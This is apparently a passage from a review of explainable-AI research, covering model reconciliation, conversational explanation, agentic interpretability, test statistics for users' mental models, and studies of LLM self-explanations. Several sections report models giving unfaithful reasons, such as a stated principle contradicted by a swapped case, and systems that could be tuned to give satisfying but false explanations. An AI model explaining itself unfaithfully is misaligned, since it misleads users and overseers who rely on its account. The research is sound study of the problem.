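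In the second study, 27 participants played the commander. Each saw 12 maps with a route and had to judge whether the route was the best possible or only passable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost five for requesting an explanation, so an explanation was worth requesting if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about seven percentage points. Participants who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly answered correctly. When the route was the best on their own map, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, perhaps because checking a route is hard work.

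These results are encouraging but weaker than they appear. Whenever the explanation was complete, the correct answer was "best possible", so participants could have answered correctly by taking every explanation as a sign of a good route. Better evidence comes from a few maps where a partial explanation showed only that the route was passable, and participants still mostly chose correctly. The study also avoided the hardest part of the method, finding out what the user believes, because the researchers had given participants the map of the building.

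A lender does not know its loan officers' mental models of the AI system. Later versions of model reconciliation try to work without this knowledge. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) mentions one that looks for an explanation that works for any of several possible user models. Another infers what the user believes from the alternative they ask about. For example, an officer who asks "why didn't you reject him?" reveals that she expected a rejection.

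In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) use a language model for this purpose on a robot arm attached to a wheelchair. If the user asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup", the language model searches the robot's records, finds that they include green mugs but that the robot has not detected one nearby, and tells the user. If the records wrongly list a microwave as closed, the user can say that it is open, and the robot corrects them.

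Letting users object is an improvement because a contradiction sometimes means the system is using incorrect information. A lender could let officers correct an applicant's recorded income, though it could hardly let them overwrite its lending standards.

A system that models its users this closely could also mislead them. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, point out that some newer versions learn which information makes users accept a plan, without modelling what they believe. These versions may then give whatever explanations users find satisfying, true or not. Two of these three researchers had already shown that a system can use the same method to produce lies if its explanations no longer have to be true.

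### Question-driven dialogue

A second design lets the user decide what to ask, which suits the way questions arise. *Questioning the AI* (2020), an interview study of people who work on AI products, found that users wanted an explanation after something surprising, and that "why?" often meant "why not what I expected?". Many explanation methods can't answer that question. One interviewee complained that LIME might attribute a garment's poor sales forecast to its boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would do better.

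*What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?* (2020) analysed conversations in which people could ask a chatbot anything about a model's predictions for ship passengers. One of the most common types of question was "what if", as in "what if I'm older?". People rarely changed two features at once, so they would have had trouble discovering a rule that depends on a combination, such as low income together with existing loans.

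Sokol and Flach's own system, Glass-Box, answers spoken or typed questions about credit decisions. It offers four main types of question, shown here with invented answers about the first rejected applicant:

| Question | What the system looks for | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | The shortest change that reverses the decision | "Without the two loans, the system would have approved the application." |
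| Why, despite the loans? | A change that leaves the loans alone | "With an income of $3,000, the system would have approved it." |
| Why, given the job? | A change that includes the job | "With ten years in the job and one loan fewer, the system would have approved it." |
| What if the income were $2,900? | The decision on the altered application | "The system would still have rejected it." |

Glass-Box explains a decision tree, a simple model that sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. A user who keeps asking "why?" gets longer and longer lists of changes that would have altered the decision, until there are none left. Glass-Box reads its answers directly off the tree, so they are always true of the system, which is much harder to guarantee for a neural network.

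Users can also ask Glass-Box whether a decision is fair. It then looks for a change to a protected feature, such as age or sex, that would have reversed the decision. If no other feature has to change, the original and altered applications form an incoherent pair. Guests at Le Merrer and Trédan's nightclub could hardly find this evidence on their own. But a dishonest lender could choose not to let users ask this question.

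Sokol and Flach warn that people could use unlimited questions to copy a model or game it. A provider therefore has a legitimate reason to limit the number of questions, but any limit also restricts how thoroughly users can look for contradictions. As a compromise, the provider could let loan officers and auditors ask more questions than members of the public.

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) describe a system that helps a user plan an afternoon with too many activities in it. If the user asks "How can I find time to cook dinner?", the system might answer that they would have to cancel a sports match. A language model translates each question into a formal query, a conventional program computes the answer, and the language model puts that answer into words. In a pilot study, users without technical training struggled to come up with questions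 and asked only a narrow range, so the system suggests up to three questions at a time.

In the main study, 131 people had 15 minutes to plan an afternoon from 19 possible goals, many of which conflicted. About half could type their own questions or click on suggestions, and the others chose from a fixed menu and received standard answers. The groups' average scores were almost the same, at 20.8 and 20.5 out of 27. Among those who could type, about 62% of the questions came from the suggestions, and half the conversations ended after one question and one answer.

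These participants wanted a good plan and had no particular reason to study the system, so their short conversations are understandable. But a provider can't assume that users will go through several rounds just because the software allows it. The suggestions also give the provider considerable influence over which contradictions users find. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 translated questions and found nine wrong, mostly in ways that led to a request for clarification. A mistranslation that doesn't lead to such a request could produce a contradiction unrelated to the system's decisions.

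None of these dialogues requires the user to predict anything. Someone who asks "what if the income were $2,900?" gets the answer, and may not notice that it conflicts with what they already believed. An easy fix to build would be for the software to ask users what they expect before it answers a "what if" question.

### Agentic interpretability

A language model could take the role of a teacher. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a model should help people understand it over a conversation of many turns, keeping track of what they know and where they are confused. "Agentic" means that the model takes the initiative and does not wait for questions. It could track the user's understanding implicitly, through its memory of the conversation, or keep an explicit record of what the user has understood.

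Such a model might note that the loan officer believes in a fixed income cut-off. It could then ask her about an applicant who earns $2,500 and has no loans, show her that she was wrong, update its notes and move on to a high earner with loans. Kim and colleagues give the example of teaching a chess player a concept that a superhuman chess program uses but humans have no name for. The model presents positions that illustrate the concept and writes quizzes to find gaps in the player's understanding. The final test is whether the player can recognise the concept in new positions. At the end of a session, the model can write a summary for the user to check.

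The principle for choosing cases comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks slightly too hard for them to manage alone. The most informative case is therefore not always the best one to show next. An applicant with five unusual features might settle several questions at once, but would confuse an officer who is still working out whether loans matter.

The paper is a proposal, with hypothetical examples and no experiment. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation may miss important behaviour, so they recommend other methods for safety-critical uses and for models that may be deceptive. They also acknowledge that models often can't accurately explain their own behaviour. To partly address deception, they suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internal workings, because a deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent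 with what the alterations revealed.

They also acknowledge that the method is hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of it, so no two sessions are alike. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that the interpretation a user reaches depends on the path the conversation took, which makes it difficult to reproduce a result, compare two methods fairly or identify what caused an improvement. They add that a model's fluent reasons need not reflect the computations behind its output, and that a model may introduce new errors when it describes itself.

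Path dependence is a serious problem for researchers but a smaller one for users. Two students can learn the same algebra from different lessons, and their school can check this by giving them the same exam. Users could likewise have entirely different conversations and then be tested on how well they predict the system's outputs for the same new cases. If two loan officers left their sessions with conflicting rules, the test would show it. Someone other than the language model should choose the test cases, since the model might choose cases on topics it had covered well.

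Unfaithful reasons are the more damaging problem, and a session can only partly protect against them. The outputs in the third step must come from running the system on the new case, never from the language model's account of what the system would do. When a language model explains itself, it should answer the test question in a separate conversation, because in the same one it could adjust its answer to fit the explanation it has just given. With these precautions, the quiz would have true answers even if the reasons were false.

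### Choosing the next case

Whoever runs the session, the choice of cases largely determines how fast the user learns. In the two-feature example, the system outputs 1 for (5, 0) and 0 for (20, 5). Suppose the user has learned that 10 is an important value for *f* and 3 for *g*, but not how the two features combine. At least three rules for an output of 0 fit both observations:

| Rule for an output of 0 | (20, 0) | (5, 5) | (30, 8) |
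|---|---|---|---|
| *f* above 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *g* above 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both conditions together | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The input (30, 8) doesn't help the user choose between the rules, because all three imply the same output. The inputs (20, 0) and (5, 5) together distinguish all three, because each rule implies a different pair of outputs. The system outputs 1 both times, which leaves only the rule with both conditions. If it had output 0 both times, all three rules would have been wrong, and the user might have concluded that either condition was enough.

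Choosing cases at random would take much longer. If *f* varies evenly between 0 and 40 and *g* between 0 and 10, the three rules agree on 60% of inputs. The user would need nearly eight random inputs, on average, to get one that works like (20, 0) and one that works like (5, 5).

The same approach works for the loan officer's eight candidate models, which differ in which of three faults count: low income, existing loans and a new job. She can submit three invented applications, each with a different one of these faults and no others. The three decisions show which faults count. No strategy can guarantee this with fewer applications, because two yes-or-no decisions can distinguish at most four models.

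In practice, she won't have a complete list of candidates. She can still write down her own rule and its most plausible rival, then look for an application where the two disagree. Naming a rival helps because people tend to test a rule on cases where they expect it to hold. The application should also be realistic. A system's decision on someone with 40 loans and no income may be arbitrary, and it won't help her understand how the system treats real applicants.

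These choices show which features matter, but not the exact thresholds. A user who believed that the output was 0 whenever *f* was above 15 and *g* above 3 would have predicted every result so far. Testing (11, 5) and (9, 5), which fall on either side of the actual threshold for *f*, would reveal the mistake.

### When to stop

Chakraborti and colleagues describe the usual account of explanation in planning, in which questions and answers continue until the user is satisfied. This is a poor stopping rule for anyone who wants an accurate mental model, since people can be satisfied with false explanations. Jacovi and colleagues set a higher standard, which is that a "sufficient enough" search finds no contradiction. They describe the search as having a limited budget but leave its size for society or regulators to decide.

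Basic statistics can turn this budget into a number of cases. Suppose the user stops revising and tests her mental model on *n* cases picked at random from those she will actually face. If the model is wrong in a share *e* of such cases, the chance that it passes every test is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

This chance falls below 5% once *e* is larger than about 3/*n*, a result that statisticians call the rule of three. So a user who passes all *n* tests can be 95% confident that her error rate is below about 3/*n*:

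| Random tests passed | Approximate limit (3/*n*) | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

"Can't tell" has to count as a wrong answer here, or a user with no expectations at all would pass.

The calculation requires a mental model that was fixed before the tests. Suppose the loan officer instead looks at the results first and then picks whichever of her eight candidates fits them. With eight candidates, there is a greater chance that a bad one fits by luck. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *e* after choosing among *N* candidates, it is enough to have

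*n* = (ln *N* + ln 20) / *e*

random cases that the chosen candidate fits perfectly. For a limit of 10%, this gives about 30 cases for a single model fixed in advance and about 51 for one chosen from eight. The increase is modest because the formula uses the logarithm of *N*. Even if the officer considered 20 possible faults, and so about a million candidates, she would need only about 169 cases.

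Each revision in a session gives the officer another chance to accept a bad rule. After a failed test, she should revise her rule and start counting again with new cases, because she has fitted the new rule to the old ones. If she goes through five rules, and each has up to a 5% chance of passing when it is not good enough, the chance that she ends up accepting a bad rule could be as high as 25%. She can reduce this to 5% by requiring each rule to pass more tests, about 46 instead of 30 if the limit on a rule's error rate is 10%.

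She doesn't need a perfect score. If she gets one of 60 cases wrong, she can still be 95% confident that her error rate is below about 8%.

These limits do not apply when the user chooses the test cases. The formula assumes that a mental model with an error rate of 20% has a 20% chance of failing each test. But a user who tests the rule about *g* only on inputs with a high *f* will pass 20 tests out of 20. The table would put her error rate below 14%, although it is 17.5% over the range of inputs described above. With 20 random inputs, she would have had only about a 2% chance of passing every test.

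If the user seeks out difficult cases, her mental model can also look worse than it is. She should therefore choose cases herself while she is still revising, because well-chosen cases expose mistakes quickly, and let the software pick the rest at random once she thinks she has finished.

The number of tests to run depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Twenty might be enough for someone who wants to understand why a music service recommends certain songs. For a lender's staff, an error rate of 14% would mean misinforming roughly one applicant in seven. If each test takes two minutes, a limit of 5% takes two hours and a limit of 1% takes ten. Few rejected applicants would test for that long, which supports Jacovi and colleagues' view that the size of the budget is partly a question for regulators. A regulator could require the lender to publish a short written rule, and the regulator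 could pay for the 300 tests.

A mental model can have a low overall error rate and still be wrong for every member of a small group. If 2% of applicants are self-employed and the officer's rule fails for all of them, there is a 30% chance that 60 random tests will include no self-employed applicants. A lender that cares about such a group has to run a separate test with random cases drawn only from that group.

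## Whether an explanation of one case helps predict other cases

Every round of a session depends on the user predicting one case from an explanation of another. If explanations do not improve her predictions, she could learn just as much from the system's outputs alone. Three studies from 2026 examined such predictions with simulation tests on language models that explain their own answers. Their results range from a clear benefit to none.

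### Routine decisions

The most favourable results come from Mayne and colleagues. They asked 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families questions based on short descriptions. The models chose between two answers to each question and explained their choice. The questions included whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave a company, and which pedestrians a self-driving car should spare.

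The researchers then paired each description with a slightly different one. In six of their seven datasets, this was another record that differed in one or two features. Using existing records avoids absurd cases. An older method, which alters one feature at a time, produced a record of a cancer patient in their thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

There were 7,000 pairs in all. Five language models acted as predictors in a simulation test, guessing the model's answer to the second description with and without its explanation of the first answer. For GPT-5.2, they were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them, so the normalised simulatability gain is

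(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without) = (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.347.

About 28 of every 100 predictions were wrong without the explanations and about 18 with them, so the explanations removed roughly a third of the errors. The gain ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for a small Gemma model. Very small models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. For example, GPT-5 nano scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro.

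One pair of cases shows how an explanation can help predict a model's answer. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently the employee had joined, while Claude cited a low salary, a junior post, age and education. The second description gave the employee more education and more time at the company, and the two models disagreed. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's second answer after reading that model's explanation, but were wrong after reading the other model's. They could not have told the models apart by their first answers, which were the same.

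The benefit depended heavily on the subject. The average gain was 42.8% for diabetes diagnoses but only 6.0% for the dilemmas about self-driving cars. One Gemma model had a gain of −30.4% on those dilemmas, so predictors would have done better without its explanations.

### A principle that did not hold

In one of the dilemmas, the car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it was following the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this would expect it to continue straight ahead when the men and women changed places, but in that version it swerved.

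Four men died in both cases, so the two choices fit a preference for sparing women better than they fit the stated principle, although one pair of cases can't prove that. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question. The two versions differ only in gender, so they closely resemble the incoherent pairs that expose the nightclub in Le Merrer and Trédan's example. A user who responded by refining her idea of "active measures" would be revising the wrong belief.

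Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model (7.7% for GPT-5.2). The name is a little too strong because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right beforehand, so some of these explanations may only have failed to correct an existing mistake.

Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining errors. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B the same questions repeatedly and calculated that someone who always predicted its most likely answer would achieve a gain of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% achieved using its explanations.

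### What the predictors learned

Without explanations, the predictors too often assumed that a small change to the description would change the answer. Correcting this error may account for much of the benefit. When the answer had stayed the same, the predictor Qwen3-32B wrongly expected a change 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% with them. Even if answers stayed the same in only half of the pairs, this improvement would account for about three-quarters of Qwen3-32B's total gain of 11.9 percentage points. A loan officer could learn how seldom small changes affect the decision by altering a few applications, without reading any explanations.

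Most of the benefit also didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and by less in the other families. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. That may be right, but a predictor apparently gets about nine-tenths of the benefit from any sensible explanation for the answer.

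Explanations helped better predictors less. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalised gain of 23%, compared with 34% for the weaker Qwen3-32B. An experienced loan officer who already predicts the system well can therefore expect to gain less from its explanations than a new colleague.

All these predictors were language models, which leaves open whether people would benefit at all.

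### People and model judges

Hong and Roth tested both by altering yes-or-no general-knowledge questions in seven ways. In three of these, a language model wrote a related question. The other four followed set patterns, such as replacing "all" with "some", swapping a key word for a similar one, adding background facts or changing an assumption. For example, GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The altered question was whether they could if someone modified them to have the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

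Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the altered questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 100 predictions for each type of question, the gain is roughly 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

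People did worst on questions with a changed assumption, like the one about the modified Oscars. They predicted only 36% of these correctly without explanations and 40% with them, while random guessing would get 50%. The Oscars example shows why the explanations helped so little. GPT-4's explanation cited the different shapes and weights of Oscars and pins, which suggests that modifying the Oscars would solve the problem, but also their different purposes, which suggests that it wouldn't. The explanation didn't indicate which reason was decisive.

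Participants' written comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. After reading that a national programme gives free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, one participant inferred that few American students are guaranteed a school lunch. Explanations could also distract. Another participant read a comparison between postal workers and people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would class police work as dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

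The language models that took the same test, which Hong and Roth call judges, appeared to gain far more. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But unlike the human participants, the judges could decline to guess, which was scored as a wrong answer. The table shows the results for one set of questions and GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. The last column gives each judge's expected accuracy if it had flipped a coin whenever it declined.

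| Judge | Explanation | Questions attempted | Correct | Correct with coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | No | 56.6% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| Weaker | Yes | 91.4% | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| Stronger | No | 76.8% | 66.0% | 77.6% |
| Stronger | Yes | 91.9% | 80.9% | 85.0% |

With coin flips, the weaker judge's gain falls from 33 points to 16 and the stronger judge's from 15 to 7. About half of the reported improvement on these questions therefore came from the judges' greater willingness to answer. The rest is still well above people's one-point improvement on the same type of question.

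The judges also tended to predict that the model would repeat its original answer. This worked poorly on the questions that language models had written, because GPT-4's answer changed on about half of them. Explanations generally reduced this tendency. When GPT-4's original answer was wrong, they made the judges 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to predict it again on those questions. Mayne and colleagues' predictors instead expected too many changes. In both studies, the explanations seem to have corrected a general assumption about how often answers change, as well as giving information about the particular case.

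On the questions that people also answered, a language-model judge's prediction matched the human one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Results from language-model predictors, including the gains that Mayne and colleagues found, are therefore weak evidence about human users.

### Unusual behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations under harder conditions. They searched thousands of conversations for behaviour that seemed unexpected, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt described someone as "hooked" on being accepted. When the researchers changed the prompt to say the person loved being accepted, the story remained a comedy.

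For the simulation test, a predictor read the conversation and a statement that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers had already measured each edit's effect and used only clear cases, in which the frequency had changed by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. Roughly half of the statements were true. The false ones were also plausible, because each involved an edit that the AI agent investigating the behaviour had selected as worth trying.

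Five predictors, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, judged these statements with and without the model's own explanation of its behaviour. The explanations, which came from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, did not improve the predictions of any of the five.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models to give better explanations, using reports from earlier investigations that listed the causes and the supporting experiments. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse. The trained models had learned to make confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, but these were often wrong. An unreliable hint may lead a strong predictor to abandon a good prediction, whereas a weak predictor has fewer good predictions to abandon.

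In another test, users described a personal conflict, added their own opinion about who was at fault, and asked the model for its verdict. The researchers then asked the model why it had reached that verdict. After training, Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, and in 82% of those where it had made no real difference. Like the reports in Olsson's proof, these explanations provide almost no evidence, even though they are specific. The larger model did better, at 61% and 31%. If the opinion had mattered in half of the cases, an explanation citing it would raise the probability that it mattered in a given case from 50% to 66% for the larger model, but only to 51% for Qwen3-8B.

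### Why the results differ

The choice of model does not explain the disagreement, because both studies included Qwen3-8B. Its explanations produced a 29% gain in Mayne and colleagues' test and no gain in Karvonen and colleagues'. Only Mayne and colleagues let it reason before answering, but this probably mattered little, since they found that longer reasoning barely improved the explanations of the two models they checked.

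Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the type of task is responsible. The records in the other study had eight to 13 features, so explaining a case meant picking the important ones from a short list, and the test then changed one or two items on the same list. In an open-ended conversation, almost anything could be the cause. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, its written reasoning for choosing *Phineas and Ferb* cited the show's popularity, but the choice depended mostly on the show's position. The model chose it in 30 of 30 attempts when it was first on the list and in four of 30 when it was last.

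The choice of test cases probably matters just as much. Mayne and colleagues used ordinary records, whether or not the model's decision was surprising. Karvonen and colleagues kept only behaviour that a screening model rated as unexpected, which removed many of the cases where the obvious explanation is correct. They also balanced true and false statements, so knowing that small changes seldom matter would help a predictor little.

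Neither selection represents everything that users ask about, but the harder one may be closer to the cases where they want an explanation. *Questioning the AI* found that users mostly want one after a surprise, and in Jacovi and colleagues' account, the explanation that matters most is often the one that accompanies a contradiction. If explanations are least reliable for surprising outputs, an average over ordinary cases will overstate how much they help a user who has just found that her mental model is wrong.

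### Confidence when the answer is wrong

An explanation can also persuade someone to accept a wrong answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI system's answers. The participants had finished high school, so they knew some science and mathematics but could seldom solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, of which four were right and four were wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, who saw different types of explanation:

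| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

One-sided arguments made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, although the effect was much larger for right answers. Only two-sided arguments increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, as an explanation should. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the rise in acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0% with one-sided arguments represents about four judgements, and the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% with two-sided arguments represents about seven.

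Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations create false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% in the group that saw arguments in favour. The study is better evidence that explanations are persuasive than that they leave people worse off.

In its most relevant finding for mental models, participants said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% for the full reasoning. Yet a different model had written the arguments afterwards, without seeing how the system had solved the problem. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct.

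These participants judged whether answers were right rather than predicting what the system would do next. But Hong and Roth's volunteers, who did make predictions, also became much more confident while their predictions barely improved, so the gap between confidence and understanding appears in both tasks.

### Relying on one explanation

Loan applications are more like Mayne and colleagues' records than like open-ended conversations, so a loan officer can expect some help from a single explanation when predicting similar cases. She should not rely on it for very different ones, because in the study the gain shrank steadily as the differences between the two descriptions grew. An explanation of why the system rejected someone with a low income and two loans may help with the same applicant after a pay rise, but it is a poor guide to a self-employed applicant with a different income, job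 history and credit record.

Even for similar cases, she should expect to be wrong fairly often. In the best result for any of the 18 models, the predictors were wrong about 18% of the time, and human readers might do worse. Suppose an explanation like GPT-5.2's has a 7.7% chance of leading every reader to the wrong prediction in a given case. If the chances are independent, there is a 55% chance of this happening at least once in ten cases.

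If the system is a language model, the officer can ask it how confident it is in its answer. Among the commercial models that Mayne and colleagues tested, explanations generally helped more when the model reported high confidence. For Claude Opus 4.5, they improved the predictors' accuracy by 17 percentage points when confidence was high, nine when medium and three when low. Across all the models, though, answers given with high confidence were no more likely to be correct. The officer could therefore use the reported confidence to decide how far to rely on an explanation, but not to decide whether an applicant deserves a loan.

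Her feeling that she has understood is a much less reliable guide. Before relying on an explanation, she should test it on a case where it changes her prediction. One altered application may be enough to reveal a mistake, as swapping the pedestrians did for GPT-5.2.

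## Whether repeated sessions lead users to accurate models

The process that Jacovi and colleagues recommend is worth a user's time only if her predictions improve over many rounds. Few researchers have measured whether this happens. Most of the relevant studies compare two ways of explaining something and test people once at the end, and some are about board games or black holes instead of AI systems.

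### What would count as convergence

Let *a*ₜ be the share of new, randomly chosen cases that a user predicts correctly after *t* rounds. The user's mental model converges on the system's real behaviour if *a*ₜ rises and then levels off near the highest accuracy anyone could reach. For a system that always gives the same output for the same input, that maximum is 100%. If a system approves a particular loan application nine times out of ten, nobody can correctly predict its decision on it more than 90% of the time. Convergence should also happen for most users, since a lender can't rely on a method that works only for its most talented staff.

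Scores taken only before and after a session cannot show convergence. Suppose two loan officers each start at 50% and reach 75% after five rounds. One reached 75% in the second round and stayed there, while the other gained five points every round. More rounds would probably help only the officer who is still improving, but both officers have the same starting and final scores.

Group averages can mislead in a similar way. An average accuracy of 75% could mean everyone is right three-quarters of the time, or that half the group has worked out the system completely and the other half is guessing.

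Individual progress is hard to measure because short tests are noisy. An officer whose true accuracy is 75% will usually score between 55% and 95% on a test of 20 cases, so a ten-point change between rounds is weak evidence of progress. Researchers therefore tend to average over many people, which hides how many are converging.

### Accuracy from one round to the next

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to tracking a full trajectory. The researchers showed 200 people a series of jagged lines, each with a highlighted stretch, and told them that an AI system sorted the lines into two classes. The researchers had actually written the rule themselves, assigning a line to class A if they had added a peak to it and to class B if they had added a valley. The highlight showed participants where to look without telling them which feature mattered.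 Participants predicted the class of 20 lines, learning the right answer after each, and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

For 51 of the participants, the highlight was always in the right place. By the seventh line, their average accuracy was reliably above the 50% expected from guessing, and in the final test it was 69.0%, though few of them scored near that average. Twenty-three people got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, which someone guessing would do less than 1% of the time, while many of the others stayed close to 50%. So some users learned a simple rule within minutes, but more than half did not reach 80%, even with correct explanations and immediate feedback.

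The published curve can't show whether accuracy levelled off, because each point is the average accuracy over all predictions so far. A participant who guessed for ten lines and then got the next ten right would finish training at about 75% on this measure, although her current accuracy was 100%.

Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the pattern the system used. Of the 23 participants who predicted accurately, 12 described it correctly, nine described a different pattern and two reported none. Some of the other 11 may have known the pattern but been unable to put it into words. Others may have predicted correctly for the wrong reasons, like the user who thinks the system recognises a cat's whiskers.

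Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, also followed users from question to question. They gave 45 people 16 passages of spoken French with a machine translation into English. For each passage, a separate program had to answer a question from the English text. Users could accept the translation or have individual sentences professionally retranslated. They earned 12 points for a correct answer, minus a deduction for each retranslated sentence, and lost six points if they missed an error that led to a wrong answer. To do well, users had to know where the translation system was likely to fail.

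On average, users' scores and the program's accuracy rose over time. The 18 people with intermediate French improved fastest. The 14 fluent speakers also improved, but the scores of the 13 with only basic French drifted downwards as they asked for more retranslations to avoid the penalty. This suggests that repetition works best for users who can check the system themselves. Loan officers can check a predicted decision against the actual one, but they are less able to check the system's reasons, which puts them closer to the users with basic French.

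Han and colleagues fitted straight lines to the results, which can show whether users were improving but not whether they had levelled off. The final scores suggest that users still had plenty to learn. Translation errors affected 11 of the 16 questions, so a user would have scored −6 by accepting every translation and 0 by having everything retranslated. The average was 45. If every passage had four sentences and at most one that needed retranslating, a perfect player would have scored 159.

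The study measured whether users could anticipate errors, which is only part of a mental model. A user might know that the system often gets names wrong but be unable to predict what it will write instead.

Explanations of individual translations had mixed effects. A third of the users saw likely errors highlighted, and the program answered 70.0% of their questions correctly, compared with 64.6% for users who had no explanation. But their average score was lower (38.5 against 46.9) because they often gave up points to retranslate whatever was highlighted. Showing users the system's transcript of the speech raised accuracy to 68.0% and the average score to 49.8. These differences are uncertain because each group had only 15 people, but the highlighting results show how an explanation can help users with an individual case without making them better judges of the system.

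### Explanations that are wrong on purpose

Baer and colleagues gave their other participants faulty explanations by shifting the highlight to one side, so that it covered only part of the decisive peak or valley:

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Participants | Average test accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
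| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

The difference between 85% and 100% could be chance, but the drop at 70% is clear. Nobody in the two groups with the worst explanations got more than 75% of the test lines right.

This counts against the view that contradictions lead users to better mental models. During training, people in those two groups were wrong about half the time, so each of them met roughly ten contradictions in 20 lines. They had good reason to revise their models, and in principle they could have learned a simple rule, which was to look slightly to either side of the highlight, since most of the decisive shape was still inside it or next to it. When asked how their approach had changed, most participants in the study described trial and error, no change or a failure to find any pattern.

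The participants had less freedom than Jacovi and colleagues would give them. They could not choose the next line, ask a question or request another explanation, and half of them finished the study in about 12 minutes. The result shows that repeated contradictions are not enough when the explanations point to the wrong place, but it doesn't show that a well-run session would fail. Because the study had no group without explanations, it also can't show whether the shifted highlights were useless or misleading.

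Baer and colleagues mention three earlier experiments with deliberately faulty explanations, in which people identified birds, classified architectural styles or solved logic puzzles. The puzzle experiment used inconsistent explanations, which sounds closer to the problem here. But all three measured how well people did the task with an AI system's help, so a lower score could result from misplaced trust as easily as from a poor understanding of the system.

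No published experiment seems to have given users explanations that contradict one another across cases and then tracked whether those who resolve the contradictions predict the system better. Such an experiment would need at least three groups. One would receive explanations that agree, another would receive true but incomplete explanations that appear to conflict, and a third would receive conflicting explanations, some of them false. If Jacovi and colleagues are right, users with incomplete explanations should come to predict the system as well as those whose explanations agree. The third group's results would show whether users can learn which explanations to ignore.

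### Asking questions or reading a report

The best evidence that interaction itself helps comes from Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*. They recruited 200 people online to learn about a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants predicted the model's output for a set of people, using only their own intuition.
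2. They studied altered versions of these people. For each one, they made a prediction, saw the model's output and explanations, and then predicted the output for a further altered version.
3. They predicted the outputs for the original set again, without explanations.

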